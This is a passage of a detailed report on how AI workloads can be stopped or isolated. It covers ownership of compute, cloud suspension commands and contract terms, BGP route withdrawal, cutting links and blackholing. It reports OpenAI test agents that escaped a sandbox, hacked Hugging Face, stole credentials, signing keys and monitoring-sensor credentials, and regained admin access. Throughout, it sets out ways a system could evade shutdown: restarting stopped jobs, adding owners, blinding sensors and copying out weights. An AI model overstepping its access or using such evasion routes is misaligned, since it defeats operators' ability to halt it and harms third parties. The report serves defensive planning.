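Anthropic is also becoming an owner of computing capacity. It has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. The first gigawatt, due in 2026, would be roughly 600,000 chips. Google will not be able to cut off access to these chips by suspending Anthropic's account, as it can with the chips it rents out. That ability will pass to Anthropic and whoever operates the data center.

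The utility's role is shrinking too. By October 2026, Anthropic had contracted for 15 gigawatts of computing capacity, much of it not yet built. Between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts of that has a known site, according to *How AI is powered* (2026) by Better Data Center Project, which campaigns on pollution from data centers. The group estimates that about a quarter of the power will come from on-site gas plants, which a utility cannot cut off. For the capacity without a known site, outsiders cannot yet identify the building owner or the utility.

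### Outside the large clouds

Some large clusters involve no cloud provider. Examples are Tesla's computers for training self-driving software and Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI is both the developer and the main owner of the hardware. A cooperative shutdown of such a cluster is quick because one company can order it. If that company is unwilling or has lost control, the only remaining chokepoints are the electricity supply and the network links.

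Governments own a modest share of AI computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study from April 2025, found that companies held about 80% of the performance of the large AI clusters it covered, and that the share held by governments and universities was falling. Public projects are still growing in absolute terms. The European Union plans 19 "AI factories" of up to 25,000 H100e each for researchers and small firms, and five "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 each, according to the think tank interface. Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data center revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects meant to give countries other than the United States their own capacity. National governments usually champion these projects, but companies own most of the machines, so an official trying to halt a "sovereign" cluster might need to contact a company rather than a ministry.

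Smuggled chips are the hardest AI chips to reach through their owners. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, and their current holders have a reason not to answer a survey or a call from the US government.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies that other people run. Such models can already do serious harm. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input, by using published security fixes that had not yet reached users. If an open-weight model runs on rented chips, the cloud provider can still suspend the account. If someone runs it on their own server in their own building, there is no cloud provider or landlord to intervene, and the only outsiders who can stop or isolate it are the companies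 that supply the electricity and internet connection.

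## How developers and cloud providers suspend workloads, and how fast

Developers and cloud providers can stop a workload (a program or group of programs running on their machines) with a few software commands, most of which take effect within seconds or minutes. Deciding to use them has taken from a few hours to seven weeks. The milder commands leave much of the system running.

### From one session to a whole server

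The narrowest stop ends a single agent's session. To end it, the developer refuses the harness's next request to the model, or the operator closes the harness. According to Axios, the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. Ending a session doesn't stop scripts the agent has left on other machines or other agents it has started. The software that launched the session may also treat the stop as a crash and restart the session.

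Revoking credentials takes away the agent's access to other systems. An administrator can disable a long-lived key almost at once, but cloud services also issue temporary tokens, and many systems accept a token until it expires. On Amazon Web Services, a token can work for 12 hours or more unless an administrator adds a rule rejecting all tokens issued before a given time. Machines that the agent has already started keep running, because they don't need the key to stay on.

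A provider can also refuse new calls to the control plane. When a customer's key leaks, AWS attaches a quarantine policy to the user it belongs to. The policy prevents that user from starting machines, creating new users or keys, and calling AI models through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting access to them. AWS designed the policy not to affect existing resources, so an agent with a running server keeps it. Automatic scaling, which adds machines when demand rises, can also continue because it uses separate permissions. The quarantined user can't remove the policy, but another administrator of the same account can.

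A network quarantine isolates a machine but leaves it running. Responders change the firewall rules so that the machine can exchange data only with investigators. New rules don't always break existing connections, so responders may also have to block traffic for the surrounding part of the network. The machine could still use any service it is allowed to reach to get around the quarantine.

Stopping the machine ends the computation and clears the memory, but leaves the disk and any weights on it. However, much cloud software is designed to keep programs running. Kubernetes, which many companies use to spread programs over large numbers of servers, starts a replacement when a copy dies, often on a different server. Responders therefore have to set the number of copies it maintains to zero before they stop any. By default, Kubernetes also warns a program 30 seconds before ending it by force.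 Ordinary programs use that time to save their work, and an adversarial system could use it to send a message.

When Google suspends a project, its unit for grouping a customer's resources, it shuts down all running workloads and locks the users out, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. After a billing suspension, customers may have to restart some services by hand. Suspending a user doesn't stop a project that has another owner in good standing, so an agent that had added a second owner would keep running after the first was suspended. Companies that resell Google's services can also suspend their own customers, according to Google Cloud's guide for resellers. A cooperative reseller can therefore cut off one customer where Google might have to cut off the reseller.

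The bluntest of these measures is to switch off the physical server, which stops every virtual machine on it, including those of other customers. This may not work on its own, because cloud software treats a dead server as a hardware fault and automatically restarts many types of virtual machine on another server. The provider has to suspend the account first, or the system may be running again a few minutes later.

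### What the contracts allow

Providers' public terms give them broad rights to suspend service immediately. Under its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS may suspend all or part of a customer's use "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party. A threat to a hospital counts even if the hospital has no connection with AWS. The customer does not have to be at fault, because the agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, including the actions of intruders.

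Google Cloud can apparently suspend a customer immediately for any violation of its acceptable use policy, although its terms also describe a slower process. In that process, Google asks the customer to correct the violation and may suspend the service if the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours. But Google may suspend immediately if it needs to protect its own services or other customers, if it suspects that an outsider has got into the account, or if the customer breaks any of a list of restrictions. One of those restrictions is a ban on violating the acceptable use policy.

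Both companies can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, which is too slow for an emergency. AWS may also terminate immediately to comply with the law, including sanctions on foreign customers, or with "requests of governmental entities". AWS could therefore act on an official's phone call, without a court order, and not breach this agreement.

A suspension blocks the customer's access to their data, including any weights, without erasing it. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and fully deletes it about 30 days later, though it deletes some stored files much sooner. AWS promises to leave a customer's data in place for 30 days after a termination, except when it terminates for cause or at a government's request. Investigators who need the weights or logs as evidence should therefore ask AWS to preserve them, or to suspend the account instead of terminating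 it.

These clauses allow a provider to suspend a customer but don't require it to. A mistaken suspension would cost AWS little in damages, because the agreement excludes liability for unavailability and caps most other liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but losing a large customer would cost it much more. The largest customers may not be under these terms. Google's terms don't apply to customers who have signed a separate offline version, and a developer renting billions of dollars' worth of computing has almost certainly negotiated its own contract. Those contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a provider could suspend a leading AI developer as quickly as a small firm.

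### Clusters that the customer runs

In the shared cloud, the provider's software sits between the customer's programs and the hardware, so the provider can stop or disconnect one virtual machine without affecting the others on the same server. AI developers often rent whole servers, or whole buildings of them, and run their own software directly on the hardware. The provider can usually still switch off a server remotely, through a management chip that works even when the main processor is off, and it can disable the server's network port. But it may have no access to the developer's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers.

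In such a cluster, the provider can suspend the developer's workloads without harming other customers, but it can't easily single out one job to stop, such as a dangerous experiment running next to a public chatbot. The developer can do this if its staff are willing and still control its scheduler.

Engineers design these clusters to survive hardware failures, which are routine when tens of thousands of chips work together. Training programs save copies of the weights at intervals and resume from the latest copy when a replacement server is free. If the provider switches off half of the cluster, the scheduler may move the most important jobs to the other half. To stop those jobs, someone has to halt the scheduler first, or the provider has to switch off the whole cluster.

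### Time to decide and time to carry out

The time it takes to stop a workload is the time from the first warning to the decision to stop, plus the time from that decision until the machines have stopped. Few organizations publish both figures.

| Case | Time to decide | Time to carry out | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS quarantines keys leaked on GitHub (2023) | None, because the process is automatic | Minutes | Machines already running were not affected |
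| AWS suspends Parler (January 2021) | Several weeks | About 30 hours, all of it notice | Parler returned on another host five weeks later |
| Google deletes UniSuper's private cloud (May 2024) | None, because nobody made a decision | Automatic | Services began to return after about a week |
| Microsoft withdraws services from an Israeli military unit (September 2025) | Seven weeks | Not published | The unit had reportedly moved its data already |
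| OpenAI stops its agents (July 2026) | 5 hours 34 minutes from the last alert, 22 days from the first | Hours for the test, up to ten days for the last known version of the model | OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems |

GitHub, a code-sharing site, scans for exposed keys and reports them to the cloud provider. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, put AWS keys there on purpose, and Amazon quarantined them within minutes, according to TechRepublic's *EleKtra-Leak Campaign Uses AWS Cloud Keys Found on Public GitHub Repositories*. Unit 42 then removed the quarantine by hand to see what intruders would do, as its *CloudKeys in the Air* explains.

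The intruders were about as fast as Amazon. According to Dark Reading's *'Elektra-Leak' Attackers Harvest AWS Cloud Keys in GitHub Campaign*, they could launch a full attack within five minutes, and they created at least 474 large virtual machines in just over five weeks to mine cryptocurrency. Even an automatic stop can therefore come too late, and it also depends on somebody scanning the site where the key was exposed. In *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, the security blogger ramimac describes leaving a key on GitLab, a site similar to GitHub. A week later, neither GitLab nor AWS had reacted.

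Over several weeks, AWS sent the social network Parler 98 examples of posts that incited violence. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day. Parler sued, arguing that AWS owed it 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, partly because Parler had not denied breaching its agreement with AWS. The case is some evidence that US courts will let a provider use its right to suspend immediately.

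**UniSuper.** Google accidentally deleted this Australian pension fund's machines. Google said its staff had left a field blank in an internal tool when they set up one of the fund's private clouds. The tool gave that cloud a one-year term, and when the year ended, the software deleted it without warning the customer. News coverage has for years wrongly described this as the deletion of the fund's account. UniSuper recovered because it had backups, including some with another provider. The accident showed that a provider can remove a large institution's machines in one automated step, and why suspension is safer than deletion when an alarm may be false.

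On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and, on September 25, disabled some of the unit's services. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the stored content. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first report. An AI system that noticed a similar review could use the time to copy its weights to another cloud.

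How quickly a provider can decide to suspend a workload depends partly on which customer data it may inspect. AWS promises not to access a customer's content except to run its services or to comply with the law or a binding order. Google reserves the right to review a customer's data and applications when it investigates a possible violation, which should let it confirm a suspicion sooner.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

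The best-documented emergency stop of AI agents began during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, which used a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and left out many of the safeguards that apply when customers use its models. The agents could reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to send traffic through it. They also used it as a message board to share discoveries and credentials.

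Some OpenAI agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to their exercises. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, they broke into parts of its production systems by using credentials they had found exposed online and exploiting flaws in how it processed datasets. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

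Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. The disclosure doesn't give the hour of these steps, but the last intrusion in OpenAI's timeline is on July 13. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies made contact. But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out. They were still running, and over the next six days they turned back to OpenAI's network.

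Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Responders who rely on a commercial model would also lose access to it if they had to shut that model down.

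OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed the message board and the unauthorized internet access in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 4, the agents overloaded Artifactory and crashed it. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the first minutes of July 8, agents were on the internet again.

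The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud vault. By 15:59, they had full control of a server in one of OpenAI's cloud clusters. At 17:34, an agent solved its assigned exercise. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

OpenAI took much longer, ten days, to find and stop every version of the model it knew of, although only a small number of its own staff used the model. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 sections of Artifactory that served as message boards. That day they also blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere in the company. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the main model and closely related models were shut down. OpenAI stopped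 all training and inference related to the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down one more, little-used version that it had found in the meantime. An up-to-date list of what was running where would probably have saved most of those ten days.

These times come from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked the independent reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13. Their review therefore doesn't cover the shutdown.

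### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI changed its procedure after the incident, and AI monitors now read agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

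On June 27, the run continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false to keep it running, which they could not have done because the alarm was real. OpenAI is also writing down who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

If OpenAI meets both targets, a pause should begin within about an hour of the first sign of trouble. On July 19, a pause one hour after the alert would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. Software can still do a lot in an hour. A script the agents had left on Hugging Face's servers checked for new commands every five seconds, or 720 times an hour.

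For this reason, OpenAI wants to take people out of the most urgent decisions. It is working on a system that ends a test if the staff it pages don't respond quickly, and on tools to halt every workload of a given type across the company. Its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants already have safety systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers there can set a limit for pressure or temperature, but a monitor of AI agents has to interpret text and actions, so it will probably raise more false alarms.

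OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation to better catch the kinds of behavior that had occurred, so it is weaker evidence about a different kind of incident. The June alert also shows that detection was only part of the problem.

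The rule is practical because the activity is mostly internal. A false alarm that pauses a test wastes some computing and researchers' time. If OpenAI applied the same default to a model used by millions of customers, each false alarm would interrupt all of them, and responders would feel pressure to dismiss alerts before the half hour was up.

### When the system has the controls

All of these stops depend on a control plane that carries out commands, credentials that only authorized people hold, and monitoring that shows whether the commands worked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got hold of parts of all three.

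The agents gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster. An intruder with that access can restart what responders stop, lift a network quarantine or delete the responders' accounts. Responders then have to use a control plane that the intruder hasn't reached. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account even if every administrator in it is compromised, because the customer's credentials give no control over the provider's systems. If the provider's control plane is also compromised, only physical options remain. OpenAI regained control of its cluster but rebuilt it completely, because an intruder with that much access can leave hidden ways back in.

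On July 13, agents stole the key Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials, so they could make valid ones whenever they liked. Revoking such a credential achieves nothing until the administrators replace the signing key, which made this access harder to remove than access through leaked passwords. On July 19, agents running a different model found the stolen key material in Artifactory's storage, along with code for using it, and made themselves administrators again. Shutting down the agents that had stolen the key would not have prevented this.

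The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The tool was working a few hours earlier, when it raised the alert. An intruder with such credentials might be able to switch sensors off or feed them false data, and responders would then see a quiet network and conclude that the shutdown had worked. Responders can check that conclusion against measurements the intruder is less likely to control, such as the electricity a server draws or the traffic the provider counts at its network port.

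An agent that takes over an account can also block the usual way of regaining access. Suppose it takes over an owner's login for a stand-alone Google Cloud project and removes the other owners. A locked-out employee who asks support to restore access may wait up to a week, because Google Cloud first contacts every registered owner, and the agent could use the stolen login to refuse the request. The employee should instead report suspected unauthorized access, which is grounds for immediate suspension under Google's terms. A company billing administrator who still has access can also disable billing for the project, which shuts down its paid services without Google's help.

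## Disconnecting one data center from the internet

If responders can't trust the software that controls a data center's machines, they can still isolate the whole building by cutting its connections to other networks. The technical steps take seconds or minutes, but reaching everyone who controls a connection takes longer. A single open connection may be enough for an AI system to keep working.

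### How traffic reaches a data center

A data center's operator has one or more blocks of IP addresses. The number after the slash in a block's name gives its size. A /24 contains 256 addresses, and each step down in the number doubles the size. The operator's routers announce the blocks over BGP to the networks they connect to directly. These neighbors pass the announcement on, and each router that receives it records which of its neighbors leads to the block. If an address is in two blocks that a router has routes to, the router uses the route for the smaller block.

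Data centers usually have two or more transit providers, in case one fails. Many also have private peers, which connect by a direct cable. A peer normally announces the data center's addresses only to its own customers, so each peering link reaches only part of the internet.

A data center can peer with many networks through one port at an internet exchange point. *Kirin* (2022), a study of a possible attack on internet routing, counts more than 650 active exchanges worldwide. Many have a route server, a machine that lets a member trade routes with all the other connected networks, often 500 or more, over one BGP session. Public monitoring of BGP misses many of these peering links, so responders need the operator's records to get a complete list of a data center's neighbors.

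Large owners also link their sites through a private backbone. Facebook (2021) describes its own as tens of thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable joining all its data centers. Some are huge buildings that do the computing, and others are small sites that connect the backbone to the internet. A request from a phone enters at the nearest small site and crosses the backbone to a large one. Cutting a large building's direct internet links may therefore achieve little, because most of its traffic reaches the internet through the small sites.

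Finally, engineers often keep a separate management link, known as out-of-band access, so they can repair routers when the main network is down. This link may be a cheap line from another carrier or a mobile modem.

### Withdrawing the routes

A cooperative operator can make a data center's addresses unreachable by sending its neighbors a BGP withdrawal for each address block. Withdrawals spread more slowly than announcements. In a 2011 test described in *The Shape of a BGP Update*, Asturiano announced a /24 block at the Amsterdam exchange and watched it from 90 networks around the world. All of them had the route after 38 seconds. When Asturiano withdrew the block two hours later, 80% of the networks still had a route after a minute, and the share took about two minutes to drop below 10%.

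The delay comes from a feature that normally keeps the internet working. A withdrawal doesn't show whether the block's owner withdrew the block or a neighbor lost a cable, so a router that receives one looks for another path and announces any it finds to its neighbors. That path may depend on a router that hasn't yet received the withdrawal. This process, which engineers call "path hunting", continues until the routers run out of alternatives.

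More recent measurements vary widely. Route changes now take an average of 20 to 45 seconds to settle, according to APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026). When the network company Cloudflare, which has thousands of peers, withdrew a test block in October 2025, most major networks kept the old route for about six minutes. In other cases the delay was over ten minutes. Cloudflare's *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025) reports that the old route lasted only about 20 seconds when a less connected network withdrew it. A data center with many connections is therefore likely to disappear from the internet more slowly than one with few.

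Some routes get stuck after they are withdrawn, usually because a router has failed to process the withdrawal or pass it on. *BGP Stuck Routes Operational Experience Survey* (Nussbacher, 2026), a mailing-list discussion among network operators, showed traffic still following a withdrawn route after 30 minutes because one of the largest transit networks had kept it. *Hunting stuck routes with the BGP Clock* (Chariton, 2026) reports finding evidence of stuck routes hundreds of times a day. A few withdrawn address blocks remained visible for months.

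These delays matter less for isolation than they seem to. A distant network with an outdated route still sends traffic toward the data center, but it arrives only if the last network on the path also still has the route. Otherwise the traffic loops or is dropped. To confirm that a withdrawal has worked, responders should first check the networks directly connected to the data center.

The more serious weakness is that a withdrawal only affects incoming traffic. The data center's routers still have outbound routes, so its machines can still send data. Most internet connections fail anyway because they need replies, but a one-way stream doesn't, so a system could send stolen files to a receiver that was expecting them. An intruder who controlled the routers could also announce the blocks again, and the 2011 test suggests that the routes would spread across the whole internet in under a minute.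 Disabling the ports prevents the one-way stream, and the intruder can't undo this if the neighboring networks disable the ports at their end.

### How Facebook disconnected itself

An owner can isolate its own data centers quickly, but regaining access can be hard, as Facebook found by accident on October 4, 2021. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of Facebook's backbone network shut down all of the network's connections. A tool that should have blocked the command failed to do so because of a bug. Every Facebook data center lost contact with the others and with the internet.

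The BGP withdrawals came second. Facebook's domain name system servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, run at the small sites that connect Facebook to the internet. Facebook had programmed these servers to withdraw their own routes if they lost contact with the data centers, since that usually meant a local fault. This time every server lost contact, so they all withdrew their routes.

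*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, reports a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC, as seen from outside the company's network. By about 15:50, facebook.com had stopped working, and it came back at 21:20, five and a half hours later. The routing data also show that Facebook never withdrew all its addresses. One /23 block containing name servers disappeared from the routing tables, but a /17 block that included the same addresses stayed. A responder who withdraws a small block has to check for larger blocks that contain it, because routers will fall back on those.

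Facebook's engineers couldn't reverse the command remotely because both the network they normally used to reach the data centers and the out-of-band network were down. The loss of the domain name system had also disabled many of their internal tools. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where security measures slowed them down. ZDNet's *Facebook's giant outage*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the engineers' access cards had stopped working. Once inside, they needed extra time because Facebook had made the routers hard to modify even with physical access.

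Anyone who plans to isolate a data center should therefore have staff inside before cutting the links, with keys and local logins that work without a network. Operators could instead leave a management link open, but the AI system may be able to use it too. Facebook credits its smooth restart to regular drills for losing a service, a data center or a whole region, although it had never practiced losing the backbone.

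The machines stayed on, but power use at individual data centers fell by tens of megawatts, presumably because there were no user requests to answer. An AI system working on its own task would not slow down for that reason.

### Cutting the links from outside

If the operator refuses to act or has lost control of its routers, its neighbors can cut the links from their side. A transit provider can do this in three ways, and they don't have the same effect:

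- Closing the BGP session removes the routes the provider learned from the data center. The cable still works, however, and the provider's router may go on forwarding whatever the data center sends.
- Filtering the routes means refusing the data center's blocks from every neighbor. Without a filter, the provider soon learns another path through a competitor and continues to carry the traffic.
- Disabling the port stops traffic in both directions on that cable, but it has no effect on the other paths.

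A thorough provider would do all three. Peers can take the same steps, and an internet exchange can switch off the data center's port, which ends all peering through that port.

Suppose a data center has two transit providers, one exchange port, four private peers, a backbone link to its owner's other sites and a management link. Nobody can reach the owner, so responders start with the outside companies.

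| Step | Links still open | What a system inside can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The first transit provider cuts its link | Second transit provider, exchange, peers, backbone, management | The whole internet, after a short disruption |
| 2. The second transit provider cuts its link | Exchange, peers, backbone, management | Exchange members, peers and their customers directly, and everyone else through the backbone |
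| 3. The exchange disables the port | Peers, backbone, management | The four peers and their customers directly, and everyone else through the backbone |
| 4. The four peers cut their links | Backbone, management | The owner's other sites and, through them, the whole internet |
| 5. The owner or its fiber supplier cuts the backbone | Management | Whatever the management link leads to |
| 6. Staff unplug the management link | None | Only machines in the building |

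The system may keep all its access until step 5. Even without a backbone, the first three steps would barely hinder it. If one of the four peers sells cloud servers, the system can rent one there and relay its traffic to the rest of the internet. It may also have set up a relay in advance. The share of the internet that a data center can reach directly is therefore a poor measure of how well responders have isolated it.

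Seven outside companies have to act in the first four steps. If each has a 90% chance of doing so within an hour, and the chances are independent, the probability that all seven meet the deadline is

$$0.9^7 \approx 48\%$$

The 90% figure is an assumption, and a generous one for a company that gets an unexpected call at night. Responders can call all seven at once, but they still have to wait for the slowest.

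Someone inside the building can be much quicker. In a colocation data center, the carriers' cables usually end in a shared room, where a technician can unplug every cable that serves one tenant. This takes one phone call instead of seven, disconnects the backbone as well, and is easy to reverse if the alarm was false. But the technician needs an accurate list of cables and has to get in, which took too long in Facebook's case. Cutting the cables where they enter the building doesn't require a list, but it disconnects every tenant, and splicing fiber takes far longer than plugging it back in. Large sites also tend to have more than one cable entrance.

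### McColo loses its transit

The best-known case of outside companies cutting off a hosting firm is McColo, whose servers were in San Jose, California. Its customers included criminals who ran botnets, using servers at McColo to control what spam hijacked personal computers around the world sent.

*Another one bytes the dust*, by the spam-tracking organization Spamhaus, says that Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for several years. McColo's two transit providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, acted only when the *Washington Post* showed them the results of an investigation, and both decided to withdraw their services on November 11, 2008. According to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008), the security firm IronPort said the link went down at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time and spam fell immediately.

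The McColo shutdown cut six major botnets off from their control servers (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). The hijacked computers kept running but received no commands. Isolating an AI model would likewise stop the harnesses that depend on it, wherever they run.

Estimates of the fall in spam range from 5% to 90%. IronPort reported more than 40%, Spamhaus about 60%, and some reports at the time two thirds. Spamhaus thinks the low estimates came from companies that counted only the messages left after their blocklists had rejected most botnet spam. Clayton found the same kind of distortion at a British internet provider. A filter there that rejected mail to nonexistent addresses had stopped up to 900,000 messages on some days, but stopped only about 50,000 a day after the disconnection.

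McColo came back online four days later, on Saturday, November 15, when it got a connection to the Swedish network Telia through a reseller. Telia canceled the connection the same day, within a few hours according to Spamhaus, or after about 12 hours according to the press report in Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control*. While McColo was connected, the security firm Trend Micro saw it send as much as 15 megabytes per second to servers in Russia. The operators of the Rustock botnet used the connection to point their hijacked computers to a new control server in Russia. The security firm FireEye thought they had probably moved thousands of machines, according to eWeek's *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies*.

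At its highest speed, McColo's temporary connection could have carried about 650 gigabytes in 12 hours:

$$15 \text{ MB/s} \times 43{,}200 \text{ s} = 648 \text{ GB}$$

That is more than the 500 GB a trillion-parameter model takes up at half a byte per parameter. A modern port running at 100 gigabits per second could send that much in 40 seconds. A one-minute lapse in isolation may therefore be long enough for the system to copy out all its weights, if it has somewhere to send them. Transit providers that were not serving the data center also need to be told about the cut, since Telia's reseller apparently did not know whom it was connecting.

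Spam volume took about four months to recover. At one point it had doubled from its low but was still only about 40% of its September 2008 level, according to eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*. By the second half of March 2009, it had returned to its level before the disconnection, based on the mail Google filtered for businesses (Google, 2009).

Later disconnections of criminal hosts reduced spam for less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in less than a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline, and in two days after Real Host did. The criminals may have learned to spread their control servers over several hosts, but the faster recoveries could also be due to differences between the companies and their customers. Google says that people fighting spam then began targeting the botnets themselves instead of the hosts.

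McColo was an easy target because it had only two transit providers and no private backbone. Persuading anyone to act still took years, and disconnecting it only gained time. Investigators could use a four-month delay to find a rogue AI system's other copies, but two days would probably be too short.

### Discarding traffic to chosen addresses

Blackholing, in which a network discards all traffic sent to a particular address, is a narrower measure than disconnecting a building. Operators developed it to counter denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The target's network makes one address unreachable to keep the attack from congesting the links that everyone else uses.

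To ask its neighbors to drop traffic to an address, a network announces the address over BGP with a special tag. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) defines a common tag so that operators don't need a different one for every neighbor. Each network decides whether to honor the tag. Those that do should check that the neighbor making the request has the right to announce the address, because otherwise anyone could knock a competitor offline.

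Because of this check, a hospital under attack from an AI agent can't use the tag to have the agent's address blackholed across the internet. The request has to come from the network that holds the address or from a provider that carries its traffic. The hospital's provider can still discard the agent's traffic on its own routers, but that protects only the hospital.

Blackholing is widely available. Giotsas, Smaragdakis and colleagues found in *Inferring BGP Blackholing Activity in the Internet* that more than 250 networks and about 50 exchanges offered it by 2017. They note that operators can also use it to comply with court decisions or censor websites, so a government order to discard traffic would not require new technology.

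Blackholing also lets some traffic through. *Down the Black Hole* (Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues) studied more than three months of blackholing at one of the world's largest exchanges. When a network asked for a single address to be blackholed, the other members discarded only half of the traffic on average. Many had set their routers to reject any block smaller than a /24, which is sensible protection against hijacked routes, but had not made an exception for blackholing. Requests for a whole /24 worked much better, but they also take 255 other addresses offline. Discarding half the traffic helps the victim of a flood, but it is almost useless for stopping an agent, which can relay its traffic through the networks that still accept it.

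Ordinary blackholing discards only traffic going to an address, so an agent behind that address can still send. *Remote Triggered Black Hole Filtering with Unicast Reverse Path Forwarding (uRPF)* (Kumari and McPherson, 2009) describes an extension that also discards traffic coming from the address. The router checks whether it has a valid route back to the sender and drops the packet if it doesn't. Blackholing the sender's address leaves no valid route, so the same request blocks traffic in both directions.

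An agent in a public cloud can get around blackholing by requesting a new address, which takes seconds. Blackholing suits a machine whose address rarely changes, such as a server that many other machines are instructed to contact. For anything else in the cloud, a quarantine by the provider is more precise because it applies to the machine whatever its address.

### Ways around the isolation

Data centers run by hyperscalers are the hardest to isolate from outside. *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet* (2020) estimates that the major cloud providers can reach over 76% of the internet without using any of the large transit networks. If all of those networks cut off a cloud provider, it could still exchange traffic with most of the internet.

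The backbones have grown since then, partly because of AI. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network for AI and more than 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States in one year. Microsoft built the network because the largest training jobs need more power and space than one site can offer. Its AI data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin are directly connected, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. If responders cut all of the Atlanta site's links to outside networks, traffic could still leave through Wisconsin or another Microsoft site unless Microsoft blocked it.

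Only the hyperscaler can isolate one of its buildings and leave the rest online, by shutting down the backbone links to that building. Outsiders would have to cut off the entire company to take that building offline, and the consequences for its customers would be far greater than those of Facebook's outage.

Satellite and mobile links don't pass through any of the cables on a technician's list. The hardware has to be there already, or somebody has to bring it in, but a forgotten backup modem or an employee's phone would do. Such links are slow for moving a model. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, sending 500 GB takes

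$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000 \text{ megabits}}{20 \text{ megabits/s}} = 200{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 56 \text{ hours}$$

Satellite and mobile links are fast enough to carry any text, including instructions to other agents, passwords and messages to people who might help. To close these links, responders have to search the building for radio equipment or ask the satellite and mobile companies to block the devices.

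Another network can also announce the data center's block of addresses and receive the traffic sent to it. Cloudflare does this legitimately for customers under attack, announcing their addresses from its own network and forwarding the traffic to them through a tunnel. A system that had kept one link open could use a similar arrangement to become reachable again at its old addresses. If it had a copy in another data center, that copy could take over the addresses, and harnesses around the world would connect to it without any change to their settings. Address holders can publish signed records of which network may announce each block, and networks that check these records will reject announcements from any other network. This protection fails if the system has stolen the login that the holder uses to edit the records.

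Disconnecting a data center doesn't stop the computers inside it. An isolated system can't attack a hospital, but it can still search its stored data for passwords, write new attack software or improve its own code, and then use the results once somebody reconnects it. Isolation also gives it a reason to try to manipulate the people still inside. If responders want to stop the machines and can't do it through software, they have to cut the power.

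## Cutting off a country or the whole internet

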